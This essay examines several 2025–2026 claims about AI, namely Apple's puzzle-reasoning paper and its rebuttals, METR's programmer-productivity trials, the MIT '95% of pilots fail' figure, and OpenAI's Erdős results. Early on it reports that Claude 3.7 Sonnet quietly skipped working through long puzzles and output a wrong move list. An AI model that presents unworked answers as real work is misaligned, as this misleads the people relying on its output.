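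When Lawrence Chan of METR, the non-profit whose measurements the AI 2027 team used, repeated part of the experiment, he found a plausible reason for Claude's behaviour. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he reports that with 9 disks or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through it. This would explain both the early mistakes and the shrinking amount of reasoning. Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (2025), saw the same kind of refusal in his own tests and argued that Apple was comparing models that worked through a procedure with models that looked for a way around it.

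Chan calls this behaviour evidence of good judgment. It may be sensible to decline a tedious task, but not to give a wrong answer instead, and someone relying on the model would want to know that it had stopped working through the task. His explanation also starts at 9 disks, so it doesn't account for the failures at 8.

### A rebuttal that began as a joke

A short reply to Apple by Alex Lawsen, who worked at the non-profit Open Philanthropy, spread more widely than Chan's careful one. Lawsen had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 write most of the paper, but he supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the worst mistake in Apple's puzzles. He listed "C. Opus" as first author and put the paper online as a joke.

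Many people took Lawsen's "obvious satire" seriously. VentureBeat covered it as a new study and wrote that letting models answer with a program had "eliminated the collapse entirely". A third paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", soon followed. Its abstract, which Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprints, calls the joke "a compelling critique". According to The Decoder, Lawsen told readers that he had never meant his own paper as a real rebuttal and that it was full of errors, and he found its success "kind of scary". In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says a researcher told him that people regularly submit papers of about this quality to conferences.

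The worst error was in the Tower of Hanoi argument, where Lawsen and Claude wrongly assumed that a model must write out its whole list of moves again after every step. On that assumption, 7 disks would need about 81,000 tokens, so models would reach their output limit at almost exactly the puzzle size where they failed. Lawsen notes that the assumption came from a human reader of the draft, while most commenters blamed Claude for hallucinating it.

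His revised paper carries only his own name, because the site that hosts it does not allow AI authors. He concedes in it that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He now argues that they chose to stop, and his best evidence is a model's message that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He writes that his overall conclusion "remains unchanged", which should make a reader suspicious, since he no longer had the calculation that supported it.

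Two of his other points hold up better. First, River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple used a boat of that size for six or more pairs. A model that correctly concluded the puzzle was impossible would still have scored zero. Second, in Blocks World, Apple asked the models for the shortest solution, but its program accepted any correct one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so the models may have been working on a harder problem than the one Apple was grading.

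Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits he could not afford enough trials for a proper test. Marcus replied that this was a victory for his side, because he has long wanted AI that combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. He also pointed out that many programs for this puzzle are online, so a model could write one from memory. Both objections are reasonable, but the result still undermines his broader claim. Developers were already letting models run code, and models that can do so solve the puzzle he had called embarrassing.

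### Apple's reply and a replication

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to a revised version of the paper. They dropped the tests with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They write only that a larger boat for the River Crossing puzzles "fundamentally changes the problem structure", an evasive way of saying that the original puzzles had no solution.

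The rest of their reply is stronger. The models began failing on puzzles that were solvable and had short solutions: 7 or 8 disks in Tower of Hanoi, 24 moves in Checker Jumping, and three pairs in River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves. The 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake at about move 40. Removing the impossible puzzles therefore changed the researchers' main result little.

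The researchers also tried to rule out random slips. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, and when the researchers turned this off for DeepSeek-R1, it still failed at 8 disks. But a model can still consistently pick the wrong move in a certain position, and without randomness it will repeat that mistake on every attempt, so its score tends to drop straight from 100% to zero.

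In July 2025, a group at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two most disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No single answer came near the output limit, but the model still failed consistently on puzzles with about 8 disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

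The Spanish researchers concluded that the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output, caused the difficulty. They had ruled out the output limit, but the model still had to get all 255 moves right, so small errors could add up as before. Ten attempts at each size are also too few to tell a gradual decline from a sudden one.

Their River Crossing results were very different. Using only solvable puzzles, they found that Gemini could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs about 200 crossings, but had much more trouble with five pairs in a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, so the solution repeats a single pattern. Five pairs in a boat for three have very few solutions, and the model has to search for one. So a model could produce a long list of correct moves, and the number of pieces was a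 poor measure of difficulty.

Chan also found evidence that supports Apple's side. Models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when he used one of the puzzle's familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of "actors and agents". Sometimes the final answer was correct even though the written reasoning hadn't reached it, which suggests that the model remembered the solution. This is better evidence for pattern matching than a collapse at 8 disks, because the puzzle stays the same length and only the words change. But Chan mentions it in a footnote, and it got far less attention.

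### What later systems do

By November 2025, language models had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which gives a model only the current position and has it choose one move. For each move, the system collects answers until one leads every other by a fixed number of votes. It discards badly formatted answers because they often contain other errors.

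Voting works because independent mistakes rarely agree. If a model is right with probability p and the winning answer must lead by k votes, the chance of choosing correctly is at least p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a four-vote lead reduces errors to about one in 96 million moves. The whole run would succeed about 99% of the time. Without voting, the same model would solve the 8-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough.

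The result refutes the idea that systems built from language models must break down on long procedures, but it doesn't show that a model can complete one alone, because people had divided the task into steps beforehand. Most real work has no such obvious division. Meyerson and colleagues leave it to philosophers to decide whether the models are "really" reasoning.

Models working alone kept failing on large puzzles for some time. In a study published in April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size. The six included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are both now well out of date. *LEAD* (March 2026) also uses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping to study long runs without tools, but it supplies the best strategy for both puzzles, while Apple had supplied one only for Tower of Hanoi.

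Small improvements in accuracy per move greatly increase the number of moves a model can complete without error. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693 moves without error, so it would usually solve a puzzle with 9 disks. One that is right 99.99% of the time has an even chance of completing 6,931 and would usually solve 12 disks. Any claim that models fail at a particular number of disks therefore goes out of date quickly, even if the models improve only slightly.

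### Who did the checking

Few readers could check the paper for themselves, and some who could decided not to. The software developer Simon Willison had only skimmed it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a blog post that shares its title with Marcus's reply, Willison (2025) wrote that the paper got "way more attention than it warranted" and that he had seen enough good rebuttals not to dig into it. He thanked Marcus for saving him time by collecting them. His decision was sensible, because he cared whether models were useful to him and the puzzles could not settle that. But the most popular rebuttal was a joke, and a poor rebuttal can spread as easily as a good one when many people rely on others to do the checking.

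Chan normally avoids commenting on new papers, but Marcus's enthusiasm persuaded him to read the Apple paper, reproduce some of its results and write 4,000 words about it within a few days. He judged it sloppy but no worse than the average conference submission, and thought the people who had hyped it deserved more of the blame. Lawsen's reply took much less effort because Claude wrote most of it, but this saved little overall, since other people then had to find its errors. Marcus devoted one of his seven replies to the complaint that an intern had written the Apple paper. The first author had been an intern, but she was also a doctoral student with several publications, and her position has no bearing on whether the results are correct.

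Marcus won the narrow argument about 8 disks, with support from the Spanish replication, but he also risked his reputation on a much broader one. In a third essay, *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that the paper still looked "basically correct", cited other sceptical findings from that year, and approvingly quoted an engineer who had called LLMs "decent solvers of already solved problems". Less than a year later, an OpenAI model settled the geometry conjecture, which had been an open problem.

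Chan thought that Marcus had made many better criticisms of language models than this one, such as that they still made things up, depended too much on the wording of a question and did worse on very long texts. Those criticisms were less dramatic, but they didn't depend on a single experiment. The investor Josh Wolfe had joked that Apple "GaryMarcus'd" the models, which sceptics took as a compliment. Chan observed that for other people Marcus's name already stood for criticism that progress would soon make irrelevant.

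## Two statistics cited against AI hype in 2025

Apple's puzzles could not show whether AI helps people at work, but two figures published later that summer seemed to. In July 2025 the testing non-profit METR reported that AI tools had made experienced programmers 19% slower. In August Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Critics of the AI boom often quoted the two figures together. METR's came from a careful experiment on an unusual group of programmers. The 95% came from a report whose own numbers don't support the headline.

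### How METR found a slowdown

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

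Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Earlier studies in real workplaces counted lines of code or changes submitted, which can rise with AI use even if no more work gets done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long each one took.

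The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes an hour without AI. It includes the predictions of 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whom Becker and colleagues had told about the study's design beforehand.

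| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 36.6 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37.2 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 45.6 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71.4 minutes |

The programmers were therefore wrong by more than 23 minutes for every hour of work. The measured slowdown of 19% is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so work that takes an hour without AI would take between about 61 and 83 minutes with it. The raw times differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted this down because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

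To find out why AI had slowed the programmers down, METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge that the programmers had. The slowdown was greater on tasks that a programmer knew well, which makes sense because someone who already knows the solution gains little from asking for it.

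The claim that "AI makes programmers slower" omits the caveats Becker and colleagues gave with their result. They wrote that it did not mean AI tools fail to make programmers more productive in other settings, and that it was consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also thought that better models might soon speed up even the experts they studied.

The gap between users' estimates and the measured results probably matters more than the slowdown itself, because much of the case for AI at work relies on users saying it saves them time. These users said so even when it had slowed them down. The experimental evidence for large gains had weaknesses too. In one experiment that reported a 56% speedup, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most programming and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

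### Why METR could not repeat the experiment

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers had taken 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. But the confidence intervals for the change in time were −38% to +9% for the returning programmers and −15% to +9% for the new ones, so both results are compatible with no speedup.

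METR itself considered the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI would save 18 of the 38 hours, but if the programmer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

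METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Participants who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any single task had taken. METR has since considered shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Each option has drawbacks. People who refuse to give up AI for one task are unlikely to give it up for all of them, and fixed tasks would lose the realism that made the original trial valuable.

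METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) was less cautious and wrote that the data suggested newer models "cause material acceleration". Some people online claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, which Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR's developer productivity research*. Within a year, people had overstated METR's results in both directions.

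*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, put the speedup at 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Surveys give far higher figures. In one that METR published in May 2026, workers typically reported that AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been in 2025.

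### What the 95% counted

The other figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors belong to Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects. They called their findings preliminary, and the only reviewer they named was one of the four authors.

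In the summary, they wrote that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. The nearest thing to a source for this is a chart of what organisations had done with AI tools built for particular tasks. Sixty per cent had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use. Out of 100 organisations, assuming that each stage drew on the one before:

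- 40 never evaluated a tool;
- 40 evaluated one but did not run a pilot;
- 15 ran a pilot that did not lead to successful use;
- 5 succeeded.

Most of the 95 "failures" had therefore never run a pilot. Of the 20 organisations that did, five succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. This is still a poor result for the companies selling the tools. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same chart shows that 50% of organisations ran a pilot and 40% put them into use, a success rate of 80%.

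The figures also rest on very few cases. Challapally and colleagues describe them as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the sample had been random, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. It was not random, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from the rest.

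The report also uses two definitions of success. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the authors looked for financial returns six months after the pilot, which they concede may be too soon. Neither definition supports "zero return", because a company can benefit from a tool without being able to trace the benefit in its accounts. One purchasing executive asked the authors how to quantify the effect of a tool that helped a team work faster.

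Other numbers in the report conflict. Sales and marketing receive about 70% of AI budgets in one sentence and about 50% in several others, and both figures come from asking executives to divide an imaginary $100. The report also gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools developed with outside partners and about 33% for tools built in-house. No mix of those rates could average close to 5%. A table on the same page lists almost the same percentages, but as shares of all deployments rather than as the rates at which tools reached deployment.

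Critics of hype who quoted the report were also relying on writers with something to promote. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that do not remember or learn, recommend AI agents that do, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors succeed. They warn buyers that the window for acting is "rapidly closing". This interest is a reason to check the report's figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

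### From "no measurable return" to "failing"

Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, gave the finding its best-known form on 18 August: "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". This wording replaced organisations with pilots, and a lack of measurable return with failure. The report had made the change easy by using the phrase "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

The next day Fortune (2025) reported a finding from the study that points the other way. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. One corporate lawyer kept drafting with ChatGPT, which cost $20 a month, even though her firm had spent $50,000 on software for analysing contracts. The firm may have wasted its money, but she still had a use for AI. On 26 August, eight days after the headline,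 Bordoloi (2025) based a rebuttal on this "shadow AI economy" in *95% Companies Failing with AI?*.

American technology shares fell on 19 and 20 August, though no bubble burst, and financial commentators partly blamed the report's 95% figure. But Sam Altman had said days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the US central bank. Because the fall had several possible causes, it isn't clear how much the report contributed.

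### Why people quoted the two figures together

The two figures appeared within six weeks of each other, and both were short enough for a headline. They seemed to confirm each other, since one concerned individual workers and the other whole companies. People who had heard that METR's trial was rigorous could easily assume the same of a report with MIT's name on it.

The two studies partly conflict. Challapally and colleagues list code generation among the successful uses of AI, while the programmers METR studied were slower when they used it. More importantly, METR showed that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, and Challapally and colleagues relied on what users and executives told them. METR's result is therefore a reason to distrust both the 95% figure and their report's more positive claims about personal chatbots.

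METR's "19% slower" result stood for about seven months before METR published newer data, and it kept circulating after that. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes the original result as having been "all over the place", but mentions finding the February update only later. METR warned that its new numbers were unreliable, which made them harder to repeat than the original result.

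The 95% figure has lasted longer, and there is less excuse for repeating it because the evidence against it was in the report from the start. In July 2026, almost a year after the original headline, James (2026) repeated it on Space Daily in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered…*. A day later, Darth Sahara (2026) presented the report as news to Russian readers in *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали* ("AI has brought business less money than expected"). In September, Zava (2026) tried to reconstruct the number from the report and could not, as described in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*. Six weeks later, Blake (2026) led with the figure again in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, although the article also cited two surveys from 2026. These outlets are small, so the articles show that the figure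 was still circulating but can't show how many people still believed it.

Critics cited the figure against AI hype, but James and Blake both used it to argue that AI works and companies are using it badly. That conclusion suits anyone selling AI or advice on adopting it.

### What output per hour can show

If AI is making large numbers of people more productive, national statistics should eventually show it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November 2026, that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years.

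The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annualised rate, meaning the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% over the three months. In manufacturing, the annualised rate was only 0.3%. The bureau did not explain the causes in its release.

Quarterly productivity growth also swings too much to settle an argument about AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked an annualised jump of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised that figure to 5.2%, because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau had cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. A booster could quote the 5.2% and a critic the 0.3%,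 but the drop does not mean that AI stopped working.

Output per hour is what businesses produce divided by the hours people work, so it rises whenever output grows faster than hours, whatever the reason. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists attributed recent productivity growth to high spending and weak hiring, without mentioning AI. Building data centres also counts as output, so the AI boom can raise output before AI makes anyone more productive at work.

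A real gain from AI could also be too small to see in national statistics. Suppose programmers do 2% of a country's work by value and AI cuts their time by 18%, as in METR's more favourable follow-up result. They would produce about 22% more per hour, but national output per hour would rise by only about 0.4%, less than the half-point revision to the first-quarter growth rate.

Britain's figures are also hard to interpret. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour there rose 2.5% over the same year, faster than in the United States. Output grew by 2.0%, and the rest came from a 0.5% fall in hours worked. British statisticians had also just changed how they measure those hours, and their previous method gave slower productivity growth. To find AI's contribution in either country, economists would have to compare firms or industries that use it heavily with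 similar ones that do not, which they can't do with national totals.

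## OpenAI's Erdős claims: wrong in 2025, right in 2026

Claims about AI and mathematics are easier to settle than claims about AI and productivity, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line. OpenAI made two such claims about problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands and offered cash prizes for many. In October 2025 the company's staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but withdrew the claim almost at once. In May 2026 OpenAI correctly announced that a newer model had disproved one of his best-known conjectures.

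Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, was central to both episodes. He began collecting Erdős's problems for his own use in early 2023 and put them on a website he built with code from ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By the autumn of 2025 the site listed nearly 1,000 problems, each marked as open or solved.

### Ten solutions that already existed

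OpenAI's false claim began as an accurate report about literature search. In mid-October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported ten such finds among problems "listed as open", and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, left out that the solutions already existed. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

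Weil's "found" might pass as clumsy wording, since it can mean "discovered" or "looked up", but his "previously unsolved" was wrong. The Decoder also criticised Bubeck for writing "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had actually done. Marcus reports in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post.

Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no published solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Meta's Yann LeCun joked that OpenAI had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post, Bubeck deleted one of his the next day, and other OpenAI staff apologised for spreading the claim. Bubeck later said his first post had been tongue-in-cheek.

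Bloom's correction took a few sentences and settled the matter within hours, while titotal had needed a very long article to move the dates in *AI 2027*. Few critics of AI hype have all the advantages Bloom had. Weil's claim depended on the meaning of one word on one website, and Bloom had chosen that word, so nobody could tell him that he had misunderstood it or lacked the expertise to judge. Anyone who doubted him could look up the older papers, and Bubeck had already said in public that at least one of the solutions was 20 years old. Rivals with large audiences and a commercial interest in embarrassing OpenAI then spread the correction.

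Bloom also kept his correction narrow. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes him as saying that GPT-5's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, drew a much larger conclusion, taking the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But a vice president's careless post is hardly any evidence of what the next model will do. Olson also wrote that the model had passed the answers off as its own, but it was Weil who presented them as new, and by Bloom's account the model had supplied references.

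### From obscure problems to a famous one

Two young enthusiasts soon made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January 2026 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. A language model had solved one open Erdős problem less than three months after OpenAI's claim of ten was ridiculed.

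More solutions followed, and experts still had to correct the count. In May a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

Many of the problems that AI solved in these months were obscure, and some mathematicians began to assume that all of Erdős's problems were easy. Bloom thought this was wrong too. On 16 April he published a list of ten problems that had resisted serious effort for decades. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. About a month later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture on the list.

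### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem: if you draw n dots, what is the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart? Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates this with nine dots, which form 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

A large square grid has about 2n pairs, because each dot has four neighbours and each pair uses two dots. Erdős improved on this by choosing a longer distance within the grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a dot well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one inch gives about 8n pairs. Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero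 as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed number ε greater than zero, there are arrangements of n dots with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n. It started from the same idea as Erdős, whose grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians had long known of richer number systems of this kind. The model took pieces of a fixed size from ever richer systems. Each piece is a grid in many dimensions, which the proof flattens onto the page. The more obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single system, only leads back to Erdős's result.

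The model's proof gave no value for ε, and a simplified version by nine mathematicians gives about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With that value, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the formula guaranteed even two pairs per dot. Will Sawin of Princeton raised ε to about 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), so doubling the dots gives about 1% more than double the pairs. These results don't help anyone arrange a few thousand dots, but the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed ε above zero refutes it. The exact growth rate is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is higher, at a multiple of n^(4/3).

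### Asking the experts first

OpenAI contacted outside mathematicians privately before it announced the result on 20 May. Nine of them, including Bloom and Sawin, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which appeared with the announcement. It gives a shorter and more general proof, followed by each mathematician's assessment. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended OpenAI's paper to the field's leading journal "without any hesitation".

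In October 2025, Bloom was the expert widely quoted as saying that OpenAI's claim was false. In May 2026, he and eight others confirmed the new claim in the companion paper on the day it appeared, so the discussion could go straight to how much the result mattered. Smithsonian Magazine recalled Weil's post and judged that OpenAI had been more careful this time.

Reporters also found reservations in the same document. Gowers had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things than producing a major new idea. Bloom's surprise was also "dampened slightly" for this reason. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the same experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent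 on the model's proof if somebody had assembled them to look for one. Nobody had, because nearly everyone believed Erdős's conjecture. She also complained that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work, and warned that readers do not see all the incorrect proofs AI has produced.

This kind of checking has limits, because OpenAI chose whom to approach and showed the outsiders only an edited version of the model's reasoning. That matters little for the proof, which anyone with the training can check, but it matters more for judgements about how the model works. OpenAI (2026) also quoted selectively. It included Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something, but stopped just before he writes that some may be disappointed by how little it tells them. In July another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was leaving academia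 for a job at OpenAI. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but a reader might reasonably give his praise less weight than his mathematics.

The process also took up a lot of scarce expert time for one result. Victor Wang, another of the nine, wrote that checking went smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

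### Papers that nobody reads

Bloom's website has far more proofs than people willing to read them. In August 2025 he added comments to the problem pages, and a community formed. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, defended an argument there against Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. Tao thought he had found a flaw, but agreed that the argument worked after van Doorn explained it.

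Then people without much mathematical training began to post papers of 100 to 200 pages for which AI had produced the proof, checked it and written it up. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," Bloom told Quanta. Brandolini's law is about refuting nonsense, but these papers would be a burden even if they were right, because a reader has to go through up to 200 pages to find out. The person who prompted the model often can't help check the proof. Price admits that he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify what he gets from language models. He and Barreto responsibly find mathematicians who are willing to check, which led to a paper with Tao and others, but the checking still takes up the mathematicians' time.

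Some of the best-qualified people have withdrawn. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying because he saw "no point anymore" once AI could solve them. Tao left the site's community to concentrate on his own work. Quanta Magazine does not report that unread papers drove either of them away, and gives no figures for how long volunteers spend checking. Van Doorn still enjoys himself and now gets more invitations to collaborate. The AI companies got a ready-made benchmark and a series of publicity successes out of the site, but left Bloom and the volunteers to check the papers.

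On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once, spanning most of mathematics. Almost all came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to a company statement carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after recognising one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, observes that the work of checking the results falls on everyone else. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs that contained a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.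 The number of papers that needed readers in the same week was new.

### What a proof checker can take over

Lean, a proof assistant, can do part of this reading. People or AI systems write a proof in Lean's programming language, in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. Readers can then know that the theorem is true without trusting the author or following the argument. By June 2026, the developers of an AI system that translates proofs into Lean had used it on the unit distance disproof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives the translation's length as 14,831 lines. The translation assumes two older theorems without proof, and the developers compared these by hand with the original papers.

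Later results in 2026 were even more famous, and one was far too long for people to check unaided. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. On 20 November he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude. The hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are distributed and is arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

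*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that wrong proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, and experts normally ignore them. Alpöge's proof could easily have gone unread too. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, or almost 14 years of reading at 50 pages a day. He published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, and the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what they had to establish: that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves this statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in the kernel. AI can also make mistakes easier to find. A 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared that day too, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

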